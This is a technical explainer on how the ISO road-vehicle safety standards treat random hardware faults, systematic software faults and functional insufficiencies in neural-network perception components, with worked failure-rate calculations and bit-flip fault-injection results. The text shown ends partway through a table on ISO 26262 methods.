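# Functional insufficiencies in machine-learning components and how ISO standards address them

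## Faults, failures and learned components in vehicle safety standards

A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming of a vehicle function that can lead to danger even when no part has broken and the software runs as written. The term comes from the road-vehicle standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It matters most for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. ISO distinguishes functional insufficiencies from two older categories. Random hardware faults are physical faults that arise unpredictably during the life of the hardware. Systematic faults have a deterministic cause in design, coding or production, and only a change to the design or the process removes them.

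Suppose a car with an automated driving function drives through a stop sign without braking. The log shows that the camera delivered its images on time, but the neural network that should have marked the sign produced no output. Several different causes could leave the same log. A charged particle may have flipped a bit in the memory that holds the network's weights, the numbers set by training. A programmer may have swapped two colour channels in the code that prepares the image, so that a red sign reaches the network as a blue one. Or the memory and code may both be correct, but it was raining hard and the network performs badly on images of signs in heavy rain.

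### From fault to failure

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish faults, errors and failures in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates it and produces an error. The error then spreads through the computation, and the component fails only when the error reaches the boundary where another component takes over the result. That failure acts as a fault in the larger system that contains the component, and the sequence begins again there.

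In the swapped-colours example, the fault is the wrong line of code. It lies dormant while the driving function is off, and every camera frame activates it once the function is on. The error is an image in memory with red and blue exchanged. If the network still detects the sign from its octagonal shape and lettering, the error does not cause a failure. If the network misses the sign, the detector has failed. The planning software then receives a description of a road without a stop sign and plans correctly for that road, so the car does not stop.

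In the flipped-bit example, the particle strike is the fault and the altered weight is the error. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never cause failures, because the system never uses the affected part of its state, overwrites it, or has redundancy that compensates for the error. Changing the last binary digit of one weight among millions will usually not affect whether the sign appears in the output, but flipping a digit that sets the weight's order of magnitude may well do so.

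A detector that misses a sign in heavy rain fits the chain of fault, error and failure less neatly. It has failed, since correct service would have included detecting the sign. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, so a component can meet its written specification and still fail. They then place the fault in the specification. An investigator looking into the missed sign, however, will find no damaged memory cell or wrong line of code. Avižienis and colleagues also concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgement to identify. ISO put cases like the missed sign in a separate category.

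### Training and running a network

A camera image is an array of numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. A neural network applies a long, fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps to that array. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The notation f(x; w) means the network's output on an image x with weights w. For a stop-sign detector, the output is a list of boxes in the image, each with a score for the class "stop sign".

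In supervised training, people supply the right answers beforehand. For object recognition, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the work, a person draws a box around each object in each training image and gives the box a class label. The developers then choose a loss function ℓ, which is large when the output and the label disagree, and a training program looks for weights that make the average loss over all n labelled images small:

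L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its label. The program runs a batch of images through the network, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. It repeats this many times. The developers then test the network on images they held back from training, freeze the weights and copy them into the vehicle.

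A detector of this kind stops learning at that point, and the car's computer carries out the same arithmetic with the same weights for each new frame. Hand-written code before the network resizes the image and puts the colour channels in order, and hand-written code after it discards boxes with low scores and passes the rest to the planning software. The flipped bit can therefore be traced to an address in the weight memory, and the colour swap to a line in the code before the network. The weakness in rain cannot be traced to a single address or line, because it is a property of all the weights together and of the images used to train them.

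Those images take the place of the specification used for ordinary software. A programmer who writes a routine for wheel speed can state which output belongs to which input. A stop-sign detector can be required to "report every stop sign", but nobody knows how to state which arrays of pixel values contain one. The labelled images cannot cover every possible input. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels holds 30,000 values, and if each can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 72,000 digits. The National Academies conclude that a specification by data "will always be incomplete", and that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that the response to an input between training examples should lie between their labels. This is hard to ensure with some learning algorithms.

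Rain can make a learned detector less reliable in two ways. It degrades the image, which leaves even a very good detector with less information. It may also be rare in the training set, and statistical learning tends to lower the overall error rate by allowing more mistakes on uncommon cases. The National Academies illustrate the problem with photographs of stop signs in milder and harsher conditions. A system trained only on the milder set would have difficulty with the harsher one. Incorrect labels and accidental patterns in the training data also cause errors. One network trained to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

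### The three ISO documents

Three ISO documents are relevant to the missed stop sign. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is the second edition of a standard from 2011 and covers hazards caused by random hardware failures or systematic failures in electrical and electronic systems. Its part on the concept phase excludes the nominal performance of those systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), began as a Publicly Available Specification in January 2019. It covers unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), applies to AI elements in the vehicle, and its scope includes "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors".

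ISO issues a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) when an industry needs guidance sooner than the full procedure for an international standard can supply it. ISO later converts the PAS into a standard, as happened with ISO 21448, or withdraws it. A PAS is not necessarily free, despite its name, and ISO sells ISO/PAS 8800 for 227 Swiss francs. ISO already lists that document as due for revision. Free previews give the scopes and some of the definitions, but readers without the full texts rely on papers that report many of the other clauses.

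### The vocabulary of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. As Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury or damage to persons. A risk is unreasonable when it is "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". A manufacturer therefore need not show that the risk is zero, and what counts as unreasonable depends partly on society's moral views.

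The item is the system, or combination of systems, that provides a vehicle-level function, such as automatic stopping at junctions. Everything inside the item is an element, from a complete system down to a single hardware part or software unit, so the stop-sign network is an element. Koopman and Widen take the item to be a whole autonomous vehicle together with the infrastructure that supports it in operation, but they acknowledge that the standard permits other readings.

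In ISO 26262, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item. When a detector misses a sign, the hazard is the car's resulting failure to brake for a junction, not the missed detection itself. Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure or an unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent, so dangerous behaviour that matches the design intent does not count. Koopman and Widen mention a United States recall of a driving automation system that, by design, rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. In their view, ISO 26262 rests on the unspoken assumption that a system that perfectly implements its design intent will be safe.

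To determine how much protection a hazard requires, engineers combine it with a driving situation to define a hazardous event. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a dark, winding country road. Engineers rate each event by the severity of the possible injuries, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether someone can still avert the injury). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. The ASIL determines which of the standard's requirements and safety measures apply. Events with low enough ratings are marked QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality management suffices. ISO notes in its vocabulary that QM is not an ASIL.

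For the missed stop sign, severity is high because a car that crosses a junction unchecked can kill, and stop signs are common on many routes. Controllability depends on who is in the car. An attentive driver may brake in time, but an empty robotaxi has nobody to do so, and Koopman and Widen call the controllability rating potentially problematic for uncrewed vehicles. The hazard's grade does not depend on how often the component fails. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, counts this as a strength of ISO 26262 over IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO adapted it. Running the stop sign therefore gets the same grade whether a flipped bit or a swapped colour channel causes it.

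Engineers derive safety goals, the top-level safety requirements for the item, from the hazardous events. One goal could be that the vehicle shall not enter a junction with a stop sign without first stopping. Each goal has an ASIL, which passes down to the requirements on the elements. The number of requirements grows quickly at lower levels. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied this process to a generic system that keeps a car in its lane and derived 5 safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

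### Why one failure may need three kinds of evidence

An investigator could start by replaying the recorded frame on a fresh copy of the software. If a flipped bit caused the miss, the sign now appears in the output, because the fresh copy has the correct weight. If the colours were swapped, the sign stays missing, and the network is likely to have trouble with other red signs too, even in bright sunshine. If the network is weak in rain, the sign also stays missing, but the network detects the same sign in dry weather.

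Before the car goes on sale, the manufacturer has to address all of these problems in its safety argument, and each needs its own evidence. For the flipped bit, the manufacturer needs to know how often such faults occur and what share of them the hardware detects or corrects. A rate of that kind means little for the colour swap, which is in every car or in none, so the manufacturer needs to establish whether reviews and tests would have found it and whether the correction removed it. Neither kind of evidence shows how well the function works in the rain, because weights that work badly in a downpour can be stored without error and run by code that is correct in every line. For that, the manufacturer needs results from rainy roads or good substitutes for them, and perhaps a rule that keeps the function switched off when the rain is too heavy.

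Duplication shows the same difference. Avižienis and colleagues observe that parallel channels of identical design can tolerate physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but that development faults recurring under the same conditions require channels with separate designs. If two identical computers run the same detector and one has a corrupted weight, their outputs will probably differ, which reveals the fault. But their outputs will match on the swapped colours, and both will miss the sign in the same rainy image.

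## Random hardware faults in the computer that runs a neural network

An ASIL mainly grades how carefully engineers must design a system, but it also comes with numerical targets for random hardware failures, according to ISO's guidelines to the standard (2018). Of the three causes behind the missed stop sign, those targets apply only to the flipped bit. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the ISO 26262 definition of random hardware failures, which says they arise unpredictably and "follow a probability distribution".

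Nobody can predict which car a particle will strike, or when, but engineers can calculate a failure rate by counting failures over millions of operating hours. This works because a manufacturer installs the same memory chip in many cars, and radiation and wear affect each chip more or less independently.

### Failure rates

A failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. It is usually given in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. If λ is constant, the probability that a part fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. A part rated at 1,000 FIT has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) takes 9,500 hours as a typical useful life for a car. Over that time, the part would fail in about 95 cars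 out of 10,000.

*SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring vehicle electronics through network traffic, notes that ISO 26262 assumes a constant failure rate over the operating life. This is a simplification, because parts tend to fail more often when they are new and again when they wear out. *SISSA* instead uses a distribution whose rate can change with age.

ISO 26262 divides random hardware faults into permanent and transient ones (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *HCCA-SAFE*). Engineers usually model a permanent fault as a bit stuck at 0 or 1 because of a manufacturing defect or wear. Such a fault can also occur upstream of the network, for instance in the inputs to a learned estimator of battery charge. Transient faults come from radiation or crosstalk between signals and don't damage the circuit. In weight memory, though, a transient fault can have a lasting effect. The memory cell still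 works after a particle strike, but a detector network never rewrites its own weights, so the wrong value stays until something corrects it or reloads the weights.

### The three hardware metrics

A single-point fault leads directly to the violation of a safety goal, and no safety mechanism covers it. A safety mechanism is a technical measure that detects faults or controls failures, such as error-correcting memory. The glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines a mechanism's diagnostic coverage as the proportion of an element's failure rate that the mechanism detects or controls. The faults it does not cover are residual faults. A dual-point fault does harm only in combination with another fault, and it is latent if neither the system nor the driver detects it. For example, a broken error-correcting circuit can stay latent because the memory works normally until a bit flips.

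The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal on its own. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on building safety arguments from engineering models, gives the formula:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

Here λ_SPF is the rate of single-point faults, λ_RF the rate of residual faults and λ the rate of all faults, and the sums run over the safety-related hardware. The latent fault metric (LFM) applies the same idea to the faults that remain. Texas Instruments describes it as the percentage coverage for detecting or preventing latent faults, and engineers usually write it as:

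LFM = 1 − Σλ_latent / Σ(λ − λ_SPF − λ_RF)

The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average probability per hour that such failures violate the safety goal. When the rates are small, it is approximately a sum, where λ_DPF is the rate at which pairs of faults violate the goal:

PMHF ≈ Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) + λ_DPF

The targets are in part 5 of the standard, but the figures below come from secondary accounts. The SPFM targets come from a blog post, *SG- Safety Goal*, the LFM targets from a set of anonymous notes, *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, and the PMHF targets, which are those of the standard's first edition, from In Compliance.

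| ASIL | SPFM | LFM | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 60% | below 10⁻⁷ per hour (recommended) |
| C | 97% | 80% | below 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| D | 99% | 90% | below 10⁻⁸ per hour |

ISO lists updated targets for the hardware architecture metrics among the changes in the 2018 edition, so anyone certifying a product would need to check the current text. Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* confirms the strictest PMHF figure, which is less than one failure in a hundred million hours (10 FIT) for ASIL D. At exactly that rate, a million cars with a life of 9,500 hours each would have 95 such failures in total.

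### A worked example for weight memory

Suppose that the memory holding the detector's weights has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, that the safety goal has ASIL D, and that the engineers cautiously treat every memory fault as one that could send the car through a stop sign. Diagnostic coverage of 99% leaves a residual rate of 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which misses the target because the rate must be below 10⁻⁸. Coverage of 99.5% leaves 5 FIT, which would meet the target but use half of the failure rate allowed for the memory, the camera, the processor and the electronics that operate the brakes combined.

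The error-correcting circuit can also fail. If it has a failure rate of 10 FIT and nothing tests it, the chance that it has already failed, averaged over 9,500 hours, is about 0.005%. Multiplying that chance by the 995 FIT of memory faults the circuit would otherwise catch gives an added failure rate of only about 0.05 FIT. The LFM for this small system is 1 − 10/1,005, or 99.0%, provided that the memory reports the permanent faults it corrects. Otherwise, those faults can also become latent.

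The SPFM is a ratio and the PMHF is an absolute rate, so a design can meet one target and miss the other. A memory with a failure rate of 10,000 FIT and the same 99.5% coverage has an SPFM of 99.5%, which is above the ASIL D target. But it leaves 50 FIT of residual faults, five times the PMHF limit. A larger network that uses more memory therefore needs better coverage to stay within the PMHF limit, unless the memory has a lower failure rate per bit.

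### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Many bit flips in memory barely change a neural network's output, so counting every memory fault as dangerous overstates the risk. Networks often store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and 23 for the fraction m. The weight's value is (−1)^s × (1 + m) × 2^(e − 127).

A weight of 1/32 has an exponent field of 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by about one part in eight million. Flipping the last bit of the exponent doubles the weight to 1/16. Flipping the first bit of the exponent adds 128 to the field, and the weight becomes 2¹²³, or about 10³⁷. Every multiplication that uses the weight then uses this number, and the results can outweigh all the others in the layers that follow. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent makes the weight smaller,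 which at worst is like removing one connection out of millions.

Trained weights lie close to zero, and the first exponent bit is 0 for any weight smaller than 2 in size. Flipping that one bit out of 32 can therefore make nearly any weight enormous. Errors in the 23 fraction bits matter far less. Later steps in the calculation can also mask an error, for example when a non-linear step sets a negative value to zero, or when the code after the network discards a box whose score has changed but is still too low.

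Software can easily detect some bit flips, such as one that leaves all eight exponent bits at 1, because the value becomes infinity or "not a number". Silent data corruption, a wrong result with no sign of error, is more worrying. *Towards an extensive set of criteria for safety and cyber-security evaluation* explains that engineers consider it the most severe failure mode because users trust an output that carries no warning. A detector's wrong output is especially easy to trust because a list of boxes that omits a stop sign looks like the lists the planning software receives on most stretches of road.

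### Fault-injection experiments

Researchers measure how often bit flips matter by deliberately changing bits while a network is running. Many early studies tested image classifiers and concluded that networks inherently tolerate such faults. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) instead tested the object detectors YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. They used 1,000 images from each of three datasets, COCO for everyday photographs and KITTI and Lyft for driving scenes. They injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into the weights and, separately, 50,000 into the "neurons", the intermediate values the network calculates for each image. Each flip lasted for one image. They counted an image as silently corrupted if the number of false or missed objects changed and no infinite or invalid value appeared.

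Bit flips in neurons silently corrupted between 0.4% and 1.8% of images, and bit flips in weights corrupted between 1.5% and 4.2%. The corruption was often severe. The table gives averages over the images that neuron flips corrupted.

| Detector and images | False objects added | Correct detections lost | Mean confidence, with flip / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 | 42% | 0.99 / 0.52 |
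| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 | 41% | 0.99 / 0.51 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 | 16% | 0.79 / 0.11 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 | 25% | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 | 33% | 0.90 / 0.89 |

A monitor would have a fair chance of detecting 333 extra objects, all with near-perfect confidence. Faster R-CNN's failures are harder to detect and more like the missed stop sign. A quarter to a third of the correct detections disappear, no false ones replace them, and the confidence of the remaining boxes hardly changes.

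Qutub and colleagues also show that average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, can overstate or understate these effects. For YOLOv3 on KITTI, single weight flips cut the score from 89.4% to 34.4%, although only about 3% of the images were corrupt, because a few images contained very many confident false boxes. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, neuron flips changed the score by less than 0.1 percentage points, although 0.7% of images lost on average a third of their correct detections.

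In a second experiment, on permanent faults, the researchers ran YOLOv3 on a 126-frame Lyft video with 1,000 single bits stuck at 1. They counted an error as persistent if it stayed in roughly the same place in at least 10 of 15 frames, about half a second. They placed the faults only in exponent bits and scaled the results to all 32 bits. Persistent "ghost" objects appeared with 1.8% of neuron faults and 3% of weight faults, while persistent misses were much rarer. When the stuck bit was the first exponent bit of a weight, a ghost appeared 96% of the time and covered more than 81% of the image on average. Because one bit in 32 is about 3%, faults in that position account for nearly all the persistent ghosts caused by weight faults.

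All these percentages assume that a flip has already happened, so engineers have to multiply them by the rate of flips to get a rate per hour. For the unprotected memory with 1,000 FIT, the highest figure for weights, 4.2%, would give 42 FIT of silent corruption, so masking alone does not bring it below the ASIL D limit. This is only a rough estimate, because Qutub and colleagues count any change in false or missed objects, even an improvement, and do not simulate what the car does next. They expect the results to apply to other formats with the same number of exponent bits. The percentages could be quite different for a network stored in 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so a flip can change a stored value by at most about half of its range.

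*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) criticises random sampling of this kind. A flip that may do nothing on an empty road could cause a collision when the car ahead brakes, and most random trials miss such moments. The paper's proposed framework, STAFI, runs the driver-assistance network in a loop with planning and control. It searches for small sets of bits whose flips do the most damage, using measures such as the gap to the vehicle ahead and lane position, and injects them when the driving situation is critical.

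This is a better way to find weak points, and it may show designers which bits to protect first. But it cannot supply the percentage needed for the PMHF, because particles strike bits at random rather than always hitting the worst bit at the worst moment. Random sampling gives an unbiased average if it includes enough trials, but it needs very many to provide useful information about rare critical situations.

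### Protective measures and their coverage

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each piece of data. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. It therefore corrects the single flips in Qutub and colleagues' experiments if they occur in protected memory. Qutub and colleagues point out that designers typically protect only selected elements because of the cost. Values in an unprotected buffer or inside the arithmetic circuits can still be corrupted.

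For a range check, developers record the largest values that each layer produces on normal images, and the software then flags or limits any intermediate value beyond them. A weight of 10³⁷ will almost always push some value far outside its range, so the check should catch most of the flips that create ghost objects. It will probably do less well with missed objects. Qutub and colleagues found that flips in lower exponent bits can also cause some of those, and such flips may leave every value within its normal range.

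Redundant execution runs the calculation twice and compares the results. In dual-core lockstep, two processor cores carry out the same instructions and a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. ISO notes that a fault goes undetected only if both cores fail in exactly the same way. But if both read the same corrupted weight from a shared memory, they will produce the same wrong result, so lockstep also needs protected memory. Commercial designs combine the two. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes a processor from Andes Technology, certified for ASIL D in 2025, that has dual-core lockstep, error-correcting codes and protection for the bus. The certificate applies to the processor, so a separate accelerator for the network would need its own safety evidence.

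The coverage figures in published analyses are often assumptions, and none of the figures below was measured on a neural network. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) assumes 99% coverage for an ASIL D mechanism, 90% for ASIL B and 60% for QM, and states that its failure rates "do not necessarily reflect reality". It assumes that a driver-assistance computer has 10⁻⁴ transient and 10⁻⁵ permanent faults per hour. With 99% coverage, one such computer would leave 1,100 FIT, more than a hundred times the ASIL D limit, unless masking or another part of the vehicle handled the remaining faults. For a check on the current in a power-steering motor, In Compliance uses a figure of 90% from an annex to the standard.

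Engineers can measure coverage by injecting faults into the actual circuit design and counting how many the mechanism catches, but there are many places to try. A fault injector that He and colleagues built on reprogrammable chips handles 144,378 possible faults, including bits stuck at 0 or 1 and single upsets. On three processor cores, it ran between 127 and 2,123 times as fast as software simulation and gave the same results. It tests processor logic, so measuring the share of flips that a network masks would still require experiments like those on the detectors.

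### From part rates to a safety argument

A manufacturer's argument about random hardware faults starts with a list of every part whose failure could make the car run through the stop sign. Each part has a failure rate and a diagnostic coverage. Multiplying the failure rate by the uncovered share gives the part's residual rate. Engineers add up the residual rates and the contribution from pairs of faults, then compare the total with the limit. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) follows this pattern, using a fault tree, which combines part failures through "and" and "or" conditions, or a Markov analysis, which models a system moving between working and failed states. The resulting rates must stay within the limits for the ASIL. The total counts hardware failures per hour, so it cannot be compared with the share of signs that a detector misses on fault-free hardware.

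ISO 26262 lets designers divide a requirement between sufficiently independent elements and develop each to a lower ASIL. This relief does not apply to the requirements on random hardware failures, so splitting the job between two detectors does not relax the limit on those failures. The second detector can still help if it catches faults in the first, because engineers count that as coverage in the calculation.

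Such an argument is usually weakest in the numbers that go into it. *In Compliance* warns that failure data for electronic parts vary widely, and that analysts tend to assume events are independent because they drew them separately in the fault tree. Two memory chips on one overheating circuit board, for example, may well fail together. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) argues that automated vehicles need computers several orders of magnitude more powerful than traditional car controllers, which makes many of the standard's detailed hardware analyses very burdensome or even impossible. A manufacturer can buy processors that come with a safety analysis, but it still has to show that the supplier's assumptions about use and temperature hold in its car.

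## Systematic faults in machine-learning software

These hardware calculations leave out the swapped colour channels because ISO 26262 treats a wrong line of code as the cause of a systematic failure. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* quotes the definition of such a failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or another relevant factor. Electropedia, an online vocabulary, has almost the same wording in its entry *systematic failure* (2014) and takes it from IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262.

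Hardware can fail systematically too, for example when a chip's designers connect two signals wrongly. ISO 26262 therefore deals with both random and systematic failures in hardware, but only with systematic failures in software.

### Why software gets no failure rate

A car's software does not wear out, so a fault in it remains until somebody changes the code. Some software faults still look random. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same moment. The failure may appear on one drive and not on the next because the timing differs, but its cause is in the design.

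How often a fault is activated depends on how often the car meets the input that triggers it. The colour swap is activated on every frame, while a fault in some rarely used routine might be activated once a year. But engineers could calculate this frequency only for a fault they knew about, and they would remove such a fault. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* accordingly describes systematic failures as not mathematically predictable, although careful engineering analysis can anticipate them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* goes further and calls it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. That may be too strong, since a manufacturer could count software failures across its fleet. However, it could do so only after the cars were on the road, and the count would apply to only one version of the software.

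For systematic software faults, ISO 26262 relies on the quality of the development work. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, state the underlying principle that developers who work with adequate rigour can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The principle does not quantify the faults that a given method prevents. A manufacturer that follows it shows what its engineers specified, reviewed and tested, and an assessor judges whether that was enough for the ASIL.

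### How the ASIL grades the work

Part 6 of ISO 26262 arranges software development in a V. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the steps. On the left side, developers write safety requirements for the software, then an architecture, then a design for each unit (a small piece of software that they can test separately). On the right side, they test the units, then the units working together, then the complete software against the safety requirements, so that each level on the right checks the level opposite it.

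Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in Part 6 for this work. Some, such as rules for writing clear code, prevent faults. Reviews and tests find faults so that developers can repair them, and fault-tolerance methods keep the remaining faults from causing failures. For each ASIL, the standard marks a method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. Running independent copies of a function in parallel, possibly with differently written software in each, has no recommendation at ASIL B, is recommended at ASIL C, and is highly recommended at ASIL D. Graceful degradation, which gives up less important functions to protect the important ones, is already highly recommended at ASIL C.

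The results go into a safety case, a documented argument that leads from each hazard through the safety goals and requirements to the finished code and its test results. For the missed stop sign, an assessor should be able to trace the goal of stopping before the junction to the routine that orders the colour channels.

The standard also treats a failed software test differently from a hardware failure. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a very low failure rate is acceptable in hardware because nobody can eliminate random failures, whereas developers can eliminate every software error on an input they know about. Each failed unit test is therefore serious at every ASIL. This rule is hard to apply to a stop-sign detector, which will normally miss some signs in its test set even if its developers made no mistake in the code.

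### Where faults enter a machine-learning project

The network itself makes up very little of the code in a machine-learning project. Hand-written programs prepare the labelled images, run the training, convert the trained network for the car's computer, and process its inputs and outputs. A mistake in any of these programs can make the car miss a sign.

**Data conversion.** One label format describes a box by a corner, a width and a height, and another by two opposite corners. Suppose the box around a stop sign is stored as (100, 50, 40, 40), where the last two numbers are the width and height, but a conversion script reads them as the second corner. That corner lies above and to the left of the first, so the training program may discard the box as invalid. If it does, the network trains on a picture in which the stop sign counts as background. A person who draws the box in the wrong place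 causes similar damage, but mislabelled data are harder to assign to a category.

Developers often mirror images to get more training data. If the training script mirrors an image but not its bounding box, the label marks empty road. If the script accidentally includes test images in the training set, the weights may be no worse, but the test score will be too high. Salay and Czarnecki also list faults in the training procedure that are not coding errors, such as using a camera mounted at a different angle from the one in the car, or a loss function that ignores safety. Opinions differ on whether every weakness left by training is a systematic fault.

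**The framework.** Developers rarely write the numerical routines themselves. They use a framework, a shared library that carries out the multiplications and calculates how to adjust the weights. One common routine, softmax, turns a list of scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

In 32-bit arithmetic, e⁸⁹ is too large to store and becomes infinity. For a sign with a score of 89, a naive routine would divide infinity by infinity and return "not a number". Testing whether that value exceeds a threshold always gives false, so the code after the network would discard the box, even though the network scored this sign higher than nearly any other. A good routine first subtracts the largest score from all the scores, which avoids the overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

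**Export and quantisation.** Quantisation stores weights as small integers to save memory and time. The export program divides each weight w by a scale s and rounds the result, and the car's computer multiplies the integer by s to recover an approximate weight. In a layer whose weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, an 8-bit format might use s = 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. A weight of 1/32 is then stored as 8 and recovered as 0.0315, an error of less than 1%. If the program mistakenly attaches a neighbouring layer's scale, and that scale is twice as large, every recovered weight doubles. Correct rounding can also change what a network detects, which is another borderline case between a systematic fault and a functional insufficiency.

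The colour swap is a fault in the code that runs before the network. In the code that runs after the network, a programmer might type a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.59, or use a class list shifted by one place, so that stop signs reach the planning software as parking meters.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) separate faults that are specific to learned components from those that only appear to be. A neuron that randomly changes its connections while the network is in use belongs to the second group, because the cause is a conventional fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set are specific to learned components, but they do not produce a new kind of failure, because the component still gives an incorrect output for some input.

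Faults in the training script are harder to repair because the developer has to train the network again after correcting them. If the fault is in the code in front of the network, the developer can correct it and rerun the tests with the same weights. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different result even with an unchanged training set, and that this makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Correcting the mirrored boxes could therefore change how the network responds to unrelated images.

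### The colour swap from cause to missed sign

Suppose the camera delivers each pixel in the order red, green, blue, and the developers trained the network on images in that order. The programmer writing the software that prepares images in the car copies a routine from an older project, whose camera delivered blue first. The routine reverses the order, as the older camera required, so a red pixel of the sign with the values (180, 30, 40) becomes (40, 30, 180), a strong blue.

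White and grey pixels have three nearly equal values, so reversing their order barely changes the road, the lane markings or the lettering on the sign. The network may still detect white vans as well as before, but the score for the stop sign might fall from 0.9 to 0.3. If the code after the network discards every box that scores below 0.5, it will not pass the stop sign to the planning software.

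A reviewer can find the fault by reading the code only if the interface specification gives the order of the channels, because the routine otherwise looks correct. A unit test can find it by putting in a single pure red pixel, (255, 0, 0), and checking that it comes out unchanged. A grey test image would pass despite the fault because its three channels are equal. Developers can also run one recorded image through both the training software's preparation code and the car's, and compare the results number by number.

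The usual accuracy test could easily miss the fault. If the developers process their test images on a workstation with the preparation code from training, the faulty routine never runs and the score is excellent. ISO 26262 requires a test environment as close as possible to the target, with an analysis of the remaining differences, and Salay and Czarnecki consider this requirement even more important for learned components than for ordinary software. The swap would have done no harm if the developers had made it in both the training code and the deployed code, because the network would have learned from images in which stop signs are blue.

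### Which methods carry over to a network

All of these checks work because a person wrote the routine and can state what it should do. The network behind it is another matter. Salay and colleagues examined 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition, of which 34 apply to single units, and asked which of the 34 would work for a learned component. (The later count of 83 appears to differ only because it includes eight coding guidelines.)

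They sorted the 34 techniques into three groups. Some, such as tests with inputs at the limits of the permitted range, apply directly, mostly because they treat the component as a closed box. Fault injection also applies, since testers can change weights at random. Others need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, colleagues go through the code step by step, which they cannot usefully do with millions of weights. About 40% of the techniques (roughly 14) do not apply at all. For instance, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes is meaningless for a network.

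*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) gives a more favourable figure from the same line of work, reporting that 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques apply directly or after adaptation. Salay and colleagues found, however, that most of the directly applicable, highly recommended techniques belong to the lower ASILs, where less is at stake. Radlak and colleagues also object that the analysis does not cover how well the techniques work against the new kinds of fault, since a technique can apply to a network and still find very few of them.

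Salay and Czarnecki reviewed Part 6 of the 2011 edition requirement by requirement. The table gives their verdicts on the main groups of methods.

| Methods (number) | Verdict for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Notations for unit design (4) | All already in use, from plain language to formulas |
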